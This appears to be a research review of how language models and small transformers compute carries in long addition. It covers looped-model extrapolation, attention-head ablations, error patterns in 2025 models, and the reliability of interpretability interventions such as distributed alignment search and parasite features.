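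Unlike the learnability theories, convergence helps predict which training runs will extrapolate. In three sets of 16 seeds, the best predictors were whether the boundary reached the end of the longest training inputs within the allowed number of loops, and how fast it moved. They predicted extrapolation very well for the group products and less well for parity.

### A reused step that becomes unreliable

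Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) asked in *Beyond the Training Horizon* whether a looped model reuses the same step beyond its training length. Their tasks aren't addition either. In the main one, the input gives a starting point in an artificial graph and a list of relations to follow, and the model has to output the endpoint. Training inputs had up to 12 tokens, so at most 11 steps.

Liang and colleagues examined two kinds of model. One follows the design of Fan and colleagues, with as many loops as input tokens. It stores its current location in the graph at a fixed token, where the answer will appear, and applies the next relation in each loop. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at that token with the state from another example. If the model uses the state as its current location, it should then apply the original example's next relation to the other example's location. It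 did so in 95.2% of cases at step 14, three steps beyond any in training.

Another experiment tested how the model keeps its place in the list. The state of each relation token changes after the model has used it. When the researchers gave the relation for step 14 the state it would normally have after use, the model skipped it and accuracy at that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. They then added a vector computed from steps 5 to 11, and accuracy returned to 93.8%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The same internal signal therefore controls steps inside and outside the training range.

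The other kind of model uses the same number of loops for any input length and passes its location from token to token, much as a serial adder passes a carry. Replacing the state at step 12 changed the result of step 13 as predicted in 56% of cases. This is weaker but still causal evidence that the model continues the procedure past its training limit.

Even so, the procedure becomes less accurate as the numbers get longer. The first model's final answers were right 100% of the time at length 12, 70.3% at length 20 and 1.6% at length 30. If each step had a constant chance of failing, the score at length 20 would imply about 58% at length 30, so the individual steps must become less reliable.

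Much of the loss in accuracy comes from the length of the input, not the number of steps already taken. At steps 12 to 19, the model was right 84.0% of the time on inputs of length 20 but only 5.5% of the time on inputs of length 30 that began with the same steps. Copying the answer token's state from the shorter input into the longer one before a step raised accuracy on the longer input to 83.6%. In addition, the equivalent would be a model that handles a 15-position carry chain in a 20-digit sum but fails on the same chain in a 30-digit sum. An experimenter who saw only the failure might wrongly conclude that the model had no reusable carry step.

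The experiments give another reason for caution about linear probes. In the second kind of model, a probe could still read a location after five extra loops in 96.9% of cases, but the model could hardly use it for the next step. The model may be just as limited in using a carry that a probe can read.

Errors in addition should do less lasting harm than errors in the graph task. In the graph task, a wrong location makes every later one wrong, and the first model never made a sustained recovery in the 21 runs of length 20 that could be checked for one. In a sum, a carry error spreads only as far as the next digit pair that generates or stops a carry. A decaying carry step could therefore go almost unnoticed in random sums and show up only on long carry chains.

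Some models also gave correct answers without going through the expected intermediate states. This happened on tasks where later operations can make different earlier states lead to the same answer, such as repeated multiplication and addition modulo 50. The expected values were often hard to find in the model until near the end. Models had to keep more of the intermediate states on tasks where every difference between states affects the answer, such as the graph task.

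Carrying allows shortcuts too, because most carries depend only on nearby pairs of digits. But an adder has to output every digit, so it can't ignore the intermediate carries altogether.

### Exact parameters in a restricted model

A tightly constrained architecture can avoid decay. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to evaluate expressions with brackets around every operation, such as ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)). Each loop evaluates the innermost brackets and replaces them with their value, and the model stops when no brackets are left. The version for true-or-false expressions has 280 parameters.

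Training used only expressions with one or two levels of brackets. During training, the parameters snapped to values that gave zero error in 9 of 10 runs for true-or-false expressions and all 10 for arithmetic modulo 10. The trained models got every test expression right at depths 3 to 30. Ito and colleagues proved that a hand-set version is correct at any depth. The learned versions had exactly the same parameters for finding the innermost brackets, though their attention weights often differed.

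This can work because the network handles the same small set of cases in every loop. Once it gets all of them right and passes on exact values, more loops introduce no new cases. The carry rule also has a small, fixed set of cases, 200 in total.

But much of this success comes from the architecture. It counts brackets to find what to evaluate next, confines attention to one bracketed group at a time, and rounds many of its parameters to −1, 0 or 1. It also avoids softmax, so its attention can't become diffuse on long inputs. Ordinary looped transformers that had learned the same short expressions dropped to near-chance accuracy on true-or-false expressions with one more level.

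Ito and colleagues note that their model doesn't directly support long addition with carries. It could evaluate a carry if someone wrote out the calculation as an expression. For the leading digit of 555 + 446, that would be

$$(0 \vee (1 \wedge (0 \vee (1 \wedge 1)))) = 1.$$

The innermost 1 on the right means that the units digits generate a carry, and each ∧ with a 1 passes that carry through a pair of digits that sums to 9. Each further place adds two levels of brackets and two loops, so this would be a serial carry that works at any length. However, whoever writes the expression has already matched up the digits, classified the pairs and put them in order.

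Another way to get very long sums right is to show the model every step. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that isn't a transformer to imitate an expert moving around a grid and writing digits. After 225 worked examples with numbers of up to three digits, it added 2,450-digit decimal numbers without error, the longest that fit in the computer's memory.

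Papazov and colleagues tested random numbers and all pairs of repeated-digit numbers, which they found to be the hard cases. Repeated digits don't produce long carry chains, because every column has the same sum, so either all the columns generate a carry or none does. The few random sums tested at the longest length probably had carry chains of only about five positions. Longer chains may well be no harder for the network, since it handles one cell at a time and keeps a running state, but confirming this would require testing sums with long carry chains.

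## Carry mechanisms and carry errors in large language models

Large language models learn addition from whatever sums appear in their training text. They write answers in forward format without index hints, so they must look ahead for carries unless they write out their working first. Most of the evidence about answers given without working comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025, because researchers can examine and change their internal states.

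### Carry chains and their look-alikes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, compared sums that contain a carry chain with look-alikes that don't. For example, 35556 + 24447 = 60003 has a chain of length 4. If the final 7 becomes a 2, the sum is 35556 + 24442 = 59998. Three pairs still sum to 9, but no carry enters them. The models were Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, and Gemma-7B, from early 2024:

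| Model | Chain of 4 | Look-alike of 4 | Chain of 10 | Look-alike of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.0% | 80.2% | 17.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.2% | 44.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 80.6% | 37.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

At length 1, all three models got more than 90% of both kinds right, and Mistral-7B got 99% of the chains.

A model with no information about the pair below the run of 9s has to treat real chains and look-alikes the same way. If it carries 70% of the time, it gets at most 70% of the chains and 30% of the look-alikes right, so the two accuracies can't add up to more than 100%. At length 4 they add up to 92% for Llama-2-7B, 110% for Mistral-7B and 118% for Gemma-7B. The last two models therefore seem to have a little information about that pair, but they rely mostly on a default, which is usually "no carry" for Mistral-7B and "carry" for Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B would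 therefore have seemed fairly good at carrying across four positions if the test had included only real chains.

### The heads that read the next pair

To find where the carry comes from, Wang and colleagues ran a model on a sum without the carry and replaced what one attention head read from a single digit with what it would have read in the matching sum with the carry. For carry chains of length 1, the most influential head in Mistral-7B raised the probability of the carried answer by 52 percentage points. For chains of length 2, no head raised it by more than about 2 points.

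The most influential heads differed between chain lengths, and Wang and colleagues conclude that each head handles carries of a different length. Beyond length 1, this conclusion rests on very small effects. These effects aren't just noise, because the same two heads had the largest effects when the researchers added extra digits around the chain. But a head that changes the answer by 2 points can't be responsible for most of the carrying unless many other heads share the task.

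The attention patterns fit this. As the model writes each answer digit, the main heads for chains of length 1 attend to the two operand digits one place lower. For longer chains, the heads would have to attend to the digit pair that generates the carry, but their attention is spread unevenly over many digits.

Wang and colleagues then stopped the top two heads from attending to the generating pair. In Gemma-7B, accuracy on chains of length 1 fell from 99.3% to 1.5%, while the same change to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left it at 96.8%. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell to 34.8%. Nearly all the changed answers were the digit sum modulo 10 without the carry. The models therefore add the digits and retrieve the carry separately, as the small models trained at one length do.

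At length 4, the same ablation lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy from 80.6% to 49.7%, but this effect is harder to interpret. The heads may have been fetching a carry from four places down or supporting the model's default to "carry". If they were supporting the default, ablation should make the model better at look-alikes, but the paper gives only the unablated accuracy for those.

### Pointing the model at the right digits

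Wang and colleagues added 0.6 to the attention weights that the top two heads gave to the generating pair. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 30% to 42% on chains of length 4, but only from 18% to 19% on chains of length 10. Extra attention should have fixed the errors if diffuse attention were their only cause. The heads fail to find a distant pair, and they also seem to get little usable information about the carry from it even when they attend to it more.

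The researchers also tried this on random sums. Before each answer digit, a program worked out from the operands whether a carry was due and which pair generated it. It then strengthened the model's attention to that pair or, if no carry was due, blocked the heads that would have fetched one. Mistral-7B's exact match improved at every length:

| Digits | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 72.5% |
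| 20 | 3.0% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| 60 | 0% | 0.2% |

Because the program had already solved the carry problem, the improvement doesn't show that the model had computed the carries and failed to use them. But it helps measure how much accuracy the model loses to carrying. A model with a window of one and no other faults would get about 65% of random 10-digit sums right and 40% of 20-digit sums. At 10 digits, Mistral-7B's unaided accuracy was 66% of its accuracy with help, almost exactly what we would expect from a window of one. At 20 digits it was only 8%, far below the expected 40%.

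On 20-digit sums, then, the model probably also misses carries that depend only on the next pair of digits. This could happen if its attention no longer finds that pair reliably, which the program would also correct. Wang and colleagues' count of errors is consistent with this explanation. Missing carries were the most common error on short sums, but adding digits from different places became far more common on long ones. The intervention does little to correct that error, which helps explain why accuracy at 60 digits stayed close to zero.

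### A search that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning produced a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a model from 2024, on a mixture of carry chains, look-alikes and random sums of up to 80 digits. After training on chains of up to length 10, the model correctly solved 99.7% of chains of length 4 and 91.7% of chains of length 10.

The original heads still handled chains of length 1 and 2. For longer chains, a new head attended directly to the digit that decides the carry. For example, in 233331 + 366671 = 600002, it attended to the 7 when the model was about to write the first digit. Another head, active while the model was still reading the operands, seemed to determine where the new head attended. When the researchers ablated this earlier head, the later head's attention pattern broke down.

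| Ablated in Gemma-2-2B | Chain of 1 | Chain of 2 | Chain of 4 | Chain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Head that finds where to look | 100% | 100% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Head that reads the deciding digit | 100% | 100% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Both | 100% | 99.5% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

Without the new heads, accuracy on long chains fell to about the level of guessing between "carry" and "no carry". A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B developed similar heads, and ablating them had similar effects. These results are good evidence for the lookahead search described earlier, which the studies of small fixed-length models had not traced to any single head.

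But the search worked only up to a certain length. Accuracy dropped sharply on chains longer than those in training, and in the model trained up to length 10, patching found no head with a significant effect at length 12. The model had already seen long operands, since the random training sums had up to 80 digits. Its limit moved with the longest chains in the training data, as one would expect from an approximation fitted to those data.

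### The one-digit lookahead hypothesis

Baeumel and colleagues extended their hypothesis, a window of one with random guessing, to sums of several numbers, where carries can be larger than 1. If $k$ numbers are added, with $k$ no more than 10, the incoming carry is at most $k-1$. Suppose the digits in the next column sum to $t$. A model that looks no further has two candidates for the carry:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+k-1}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

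The hypothesis is that the model picks a carry at random when two values are possible. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28 and the carry from the units could be anything from 0 to 3, so the tens digits alone allow a carry of either 2 or 3 into the hundreds.

The candidates differ more often when there are more numbers to add. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that accuracy on the first digit would fall from 97.4% with two numbers to 55.5% with ten. Mistral-7B and the Gemma models had accuracy close to or below these predictions, especially with eight or more numbers.

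However, this decline comes mostly from the random guessing, not from the limited lookahead. With uniform digits, the candidates differ in a share $(k-1)/10$ of cases, but they are rarely equally likely. When ten numbers are added, the carry from the units is usually 4 or 5, so a model could often make a good guess. For the hundreds digit of three-digit numbers, the accuracies should be:

| Numbers added | Prediction in the paper | Uniform digits, random guess | Uniform digits, likelier carry |
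|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | about 93% |

A model with a window of one could therefore still do well with ten numbers. The poor results on long lists suggest that the models have trouble with other steps, such as adding the digits in a column or estimating a typical carry.

### What the models know beyond the next digit

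For two numbers, the hypothesis correctly identifies the difficult sums but exaggerates how difficult they are. Baeumel and colleagues tested sums such as 246 + 155 = 401, where a carry from the units passes through the tens, and 256 + 142 = 398, where the tens also sum to 9 but no carry arrives. They used 100 sums of each kind. Accuracy on the first digit was:

| Model | Carry passes through the tens | No carry arrives | Average |
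|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 87% |

The models got 96% to 100% of first digits right when the tens digits didn't sum to 9. But a model that ignored the units could average at most 50% on these two tests, whichever answer it gave by default. All four models did much better, so they must use some information from the units.

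Random sums lead to the same conclusion for Gemma-2-9B, the largest of these models. Given the number ranges in the test, a rule that ignores the units could get at most about 96% of first digits right. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8%, or 99.2% when the prompt included a solved example.

The results for Mistral-7B don't quite agree with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that it could hardly distinguish a chain of length 2 from its look-alike. At that length, their sums had five digits instead of three. The results may differ because the model doesn't look as far ahead when the operands are longer, or because the two groups used different prompts.

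Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the state from which Mistral-7B and the Gemma models write the hundreds digit. The probes could read the tens digit of the answer fairly well, but their accuracy on the units digit was below 24%. The researchers took this as evidence that the models ignore the units. But the units affect the hundreds digit only through the carry, and if the state contained only that carry, the best possible guess at the units digit of the answer would be right 19% of the time. The low accuracy is therefore compatible with a state that encodes the carry perfectly.

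A later version of the paper adds an intervention on feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B that earlier work had linked to the tens digit. The researchers ran the model on sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and inserted the values these neurons have in sums such as 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens digits produce a carry. Across 200 pairs of sums, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

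In this example, the first digit would change from 5 to 6, not to 8, the first digit of the other sum. The neurons therefore seem to pass on a carry without the rest of the hundreds calculation. This is good evidence for a route from the tens to the hundreds, but the same neurons might also pass on a carry that began in the units. To test this, an experimenter could use tens digits that sum to 9 and change only whether the units generate a carry.

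Llama-3's accuracy depends heavily on how it splits numbers into tokens. It reads and writes up to three digits as one token, and the 8-billion-parameter version got at least 99% of the three-digit tests right, including those with a 9 in the tens. In six-digit sums, it has to write the first three digits before the last three. The 70-billion-parameter version got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums where the hundreds generated a carry, and 48% of sums where a carry from the tens passed through the hundreds. The test included no look-alikes, so the drop could reflect either guessing or a default to "no carry".

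### Carries as an estimated size

The models may not have a window with a sharp edge at all. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that a model estimates the size of everything to the right of the current digit and rounds the result down to get the carry. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ places to the right, the exact value is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

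and the carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. For the leading digit of 555 + 446, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.011 = 1.001, so the carry is 1. For 555 + 444 it is 0.999, and the carry is 0. In their model, the network's estimate equals $\Phi$ plus random noise, and it gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, with 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were common when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The best fit had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The standard deviation rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

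A strict window of one would produce errors over a wider range of $\Phi$. With three numbers, it could not determine the carry when the next column sums to 8, 9, 18 or 19, where $\Phi$ is up to 0.2 from a whole number. With noise of 0.05, however, the error rate is already below 5% at a distance of 0.1. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to use more than the next column, but with less and less precision.

The window would then have no sharp cutoff. In a sum of two numbers, a pair three places down changes $\Phi$ by at most 0.018, well below the noise, so the model would be almost guessing on long chains. A pair two places down can change it by up to 0.18, enough to help in many cases. With noise of 0.05, a model would get about 69% of Baeumel and colleagues' sums right when the carry passes through the tens and 76% when no carry arrives. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The close match is partly luck,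 because the noise level comes from a different model and task, but a noisy estimate explains why the scores lie between guessing and full accuracy.

The evidence from inside Qwen3-4B is less clear. In the final layer, states with the same column sum lie along a path ordered by $\Phi$, and those that lead to errors lie near the boundaries between digits. Wen and colleagues could change a digit by pushing the state along this path. But the final layer comes just before the output, so a push from typical "4" states towards typical "5" states should favor a 5 whether or not the direction represents a carry.

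The correction experiment used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the final layer, then calculated each digit from these. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry made 96.0% of digits correct, while replacing the probe's column sum with the true sum made only 90.5% correct. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to add the columns more reliably than it represents the carries.

### Approximate size and exact last digits

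Circuits for short sums also combine an estimate of size with exact digits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, while another uses a lookup to find that adding 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, without a separate step that carries the 1. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, which does carry the 1.

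This works for two-digit sums because the last digit corrects a rough estimate. In a long sum, the model has to write the first digit long before the last. The estimate would have to be accurate to one part in 100,000 to distinguish 49999 + 50000 from 49999 + 50001. A model that relied only on such an estimate would carry correctly through short carry chains but fail on long ones.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three open models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a helix, with circular parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers and a straight part that grows with the number. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix. This explains how a model might add within a single token, where it needs no separate carry, but not how a carry gets from one token to another, which is the difficulty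 in long sums.

### Errors in the leading models of 2025

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models on random sums of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (both August 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (earlier that year), and were prompted to give only the answer. Accuracy fell with length in every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and even that version made some errors.

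They looked for two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment error, the answer starts with at least six digits that would be correct if one operand were shifted by up to ten places. In a borderline-carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right, including any carry into it, sums to 9 or 10. The model either carries when the sum is 9 or fails to carry when it is 10.

| Model | Errors of either kind | More common kind |
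|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Borderline carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

Misalignment depends partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so the last group is often shorter, and the model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1, which seems to group digits the same way, most often shifted an operand by three places. The Gemini models, which seem to use a separate token for each digit, usually shifted an operand by one place.

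To test whether borderline-carry errors were independent, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many each model got right before its first error. If errors are independent and each column has the same chance $p$ of one, the count should follow a geometric distribution. The counts often fitted that distribution closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although some models were more accurate at the last borderline column.

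Nearly independent errors could come from either an exact carry rule with random slips or a bounded window. Random sums place the runs of 9s independently of each other, so a model that guesses at each run makes independent mistakes. The size of $p$ is more informative than the shape of the distribution. About 53% of borderline columns have digits that sum to 9, so a model with a window of one that guessed on these columns would have a $p$ of about 0.26 and get only about 1% of the selected sums right. A much lower $p$ would rule out that model but not one with a wider window.

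### When models write out their working

Carrying can be much easier for a model that writes out its working. If the model lists the digits, starts from the units and writes down each carry, the next step depends on only a few tokens, and the model no longer has to look ahead through a run of 9s. But it still has to find the right digits in an increasingly long text and copy them correctly.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied how accuracy declines in models that can reason before they answer. They tested three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) on addition and seven other repetitive tasks. They propose that attention picks up small errors from irrelevant tokens, that these build up with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold.

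They assume that the largest error in an answer has $q$ independent components, each normally distributed with a standard deviation proportional to the length $c$. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. For $q = 2$ this becomes $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. Accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then falls quickly. With $r = 0.0001$, the law compares with independent slips as follows, if both give the same accuracy at 100 digits:

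| Digits | Error law | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Raju and Netrapalli report that independent slips at each token don't fit their data well. This result and the seemingly contradictory one in *AI-rithmetic* can both be right. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues held the number of borderline columns fixed, which kept the sums at about 75 digits, and left out other kinds of error. Slips could be independent within sums of one length and still become more frequent as sums get longer.

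The error law fitted ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. All three models followed the law when the researchers gave them an explicit algorithm, which was to split the numbers into lists of digits, work through the lists and write down every intermediate result. The prompt avoided the word "addition" to make the models less likely to fall back on a method they had already learned.

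Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro normally uses different methods for different lengths. If so, it uses a single length-independent procedure only when the prompt supplies one. The evidence is indirect because they compared only final answers. Misalignment, the most common error that Bie and colleagues found in this model, could also make accuracy uneven.

Accuracy fell with length even when the prompt included the algorithm, so these failures can't come from not knowing the procedure. Labels on the digits might help, as index hints do in small models. When prompted to write numbers as polynomials, with a power of $x$ marking each digit's place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

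### Soft windows and random slips

For open models that answer directly, a soft window of one or two places fits the evidence best. An exact rule with random errors would not explain why accuracy depends so heavily on the length of the carry chain, and a strict window of one place would not explain the results on three-digit sums. Fine-tuned models use the attention heads they had before fine-tuning for short chains and a search for longer ones, up to about the length of the longest chains in training. Models that write out their working more plausibly follow an exact procedure unreliably, because part of the procedure is in the text.

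The direct answers of the larger 2025 models could come from either a window or a noisy estimate. *AI-rithmetic* groups together borderline columns that would separate the two:

| Digits in the column sum to | Carry into the column | Correct carry out | Strict window of one | Noisy estimate of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | 1 | Guesses | Unreliable |
| 9 | No | 0 | Guesses | Unreliable |
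| 10 | No | 1 | Always right | Unreliable |
| 8 | Yes | 0 | Always right | Unreliable |

If all the errors came from columns whose digits sum to 9, the models would probably be using a window. If errors were also common in the other two rows, a noisy estimate would be more likely. If the models used an exact rule with random slips, the error rate would be about the same in all four rows, regardless of the length of the chain below, and in columns far from the threshold. Bie and colleagues found far fewer errors in those columns, which is evidence against completely random slips.

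The leading models of late 2026 are more than a year newer than any of these, so the error rates above may not apply to them. The comparison needs only the sums and the models' answers, so researchers could repeat it on newer models without access to their internal states.

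## How far interventions on carry variables can be trusted

Many of the findings about carries come from interventions, in which a researcher changes a model's internal state and the answer changes as if a carry had been added or removed. These results show that the state can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to carry, since a large enough change to the state can alter the answer in ways that never occur in ordinary operation.

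### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network works like a given algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables and matches each variable to part of the network's internal state. If the network works like the algorithm, changing a variable in the algorithm should produce the same new answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

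*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies this test to the carry in two-digit addition. In its example, 17 + 25 = 42 has a carry from the units, and 30 + 47 = 77 has none. If the algorithm takes its carry from the second sum and everything else from the first, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer becomes 32. The experimenter copies the supposed carry state from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. An answer of 32 counts as a success, and the score is the success rate over many pairs of sums.

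The state at one token consists of thousands of numbers, most of which have little to do with the carry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding the relevant part. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a rotation of the state so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates gives the predicted answer as often as possible. At its best layer, DAS produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 35% of the time in Gemma-2-2B.

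An intervention that did nothing would score about 25% on the benchmark, because the answer should stay the same for about a quarter of the pairs. Half of the pairs are random, and two random sums have the same carry about half the time. The other half always require a change. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured 26% for randomly chosen subspaces. With a new method, they raised the best score for Gemma-2-2B to 46%, though this result comes from a single run.

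Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a nonlinear form that the methods can't isolate. The first explanation is plausible for Llama-3.1-8B, which writes the whole answer to a two-digit sum as one token and may not need a separate carry. Even a perfect score would be little evidence about long carry chains, because the carry out of the units depends only on the units pair. A model that looks only one column back for carries could have exactly the same variable.

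### Parasite features

A high score can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intervention can pass the swap test by connecting two unrelated directions in a model's internal state. Suppose one direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and pushing along another changes the answer by 10. An alignment method can learn to read from the first and write to the second. The swap then changes the answer as a carry would, even if the model itself never connects the two directions.

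The algebra is short. Swapping one linear coordinate changes the state $h_b$ of the original sum to

$$h' = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w,$$

where $h_s$ is the state from the other sum, $r$ is the direction that the method reads and $w$ is the direction that it writes. Let $d$ be the direction that separates the sums by carry, and $v$ the direction that shifts the answer. If they are at right angles, the method can choose

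$$r = d, \qquad w = d + \lambda v.$$

Suppose sums with a carry lie at +1 along $d$ and sums without one lie at −1. Copying the reading along $d$ from a sum without a carry into a sum with one changes it by −2, which pushes the state by $-2\lambda$ along $v$. The method can make $\lambda$ large enough to change the answer. But a large $\lambda$ also amplifies small differences between sums with the same carry, so those sums have to lie close together along $d$.

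Sutter and colleagues proved that if the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group, some linear map passes every swap test, whatever the two directions mean. Rotations are safer, but a rotation can still pass every test this way if the groups are much further apart. They need the extra distance because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference.

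They first demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd rule, finding an intervention in the language model Pythia-1B that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. Then, on the benchmark's carry task in Llama-3.1-8B, they let DAS apply a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. The resulting interventions could control the tens digit in many layers where plain rotations had failed.

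Sutter and colleagues trained the same method to change the answer by $n$ instead of 10 whenever the carry changed, for every $n$ from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each value. No addition algorithm changes the answer by 7 when the units carry, so success at changing it by 10 is very weak evidence that the model has a carry variable there.

To see what the intervention was doing, researchers moved the states of random test sums to points throughout the learned two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. The states with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving the states along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. In a comparison with verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively, as expected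 when the model uses the direction that separates the inputs.

Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently doesn't depend on the two dimensions, although Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components could have compensated. The experiment with other values of $n$ is stronger evidence against the intervention, but it doesn't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model or one encoded nonlinearly.

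An earlier dispute raised a similar issue. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described interventions that combine a direction that doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction that the model doesn't normally activate. Wu and colleagues replied that real representations can partly overlap with directions that don't affect the output, so using such a direction doesn't make an intervention false. Sutter and colleagues accept that point but raise a different objection. They argue that a parasite feature is false because its two directions are causally unrelated.

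"Unrelated" isn't fully defined, which matters more for carries than for grammar. A subject's gender clearly doesn't affect whether the verb is plural, but a carry is supposed to change the tens digit. The argument against the carry intervention must therefore rest on the geometry and on the impossible values of $n$.

Muratore and Mathis also found that being able to control a model's answer doesn't mean having found its carry. They trained a controller to push Gemma-2-2B towards the sum with the carry or the sum without it, and it succeeded for 63.7% of requests. Copying the state from another addition problem at the same place in the model succeeded only 50.8% of the time, which is about chance.

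### When the swap fails

Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model that can write out its working, with the finished model. The finished model had received further training, including reinforcement learning. At the end of the prompt, linear probes correctly identified whether there was an incoming carry 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the finished model. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time.

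Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways:

- **Probe directions.** Dalton moved the state along the probe's direction to the typical value for the opposite carry. This favored the predicted answer no more than equally large pushes in three random directions.
- **A learned subspace.** A version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the early version and 12.5% in the finished model, although it swapped about half the state.
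- **Direct transfer.** Dalton copied the complete states of the eight tokens just before the model worked out a column. On 64 pairs, this never produced the full predicted answer.

In the last two tests, Dalton chose the pairs so that changing the carry should change only one answer digit. An intervention counted as a success only if that digit changed correctly and all the others stayed the same. This is a good safeguard against counting an intervention as a success when it simply disrupts the model.

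Dalton applied some of the pushes along the probe directions two-thirds of the way through the written working, where the probes barely did better than guessing. Directions that identify the carry so poorly are unlikely to control it, which makes their failure less surprising.

Dalton concludes that the results don't support a simple account in which one easily isolated state holds the carry. But they don't show that carry information is absent. The model could spread it over more tokens or layers, represent it nonlinearly, or use different methods on different sums. The experiments may also have tested the wrong places or been based on the wrong kind of carry variable.

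When a model writes out its working, changing the states of eight tokens leaves the earlier text in place, so the model may be able to read the original carry again. In a separate test, Dalton blocked the finished model's attention to a passage that applied a carry. This disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random passage. Also blocking the passage just before it, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the answer more than blocking a random pair of passages, but it affected other digits too, so it doesn't isolate the carry.

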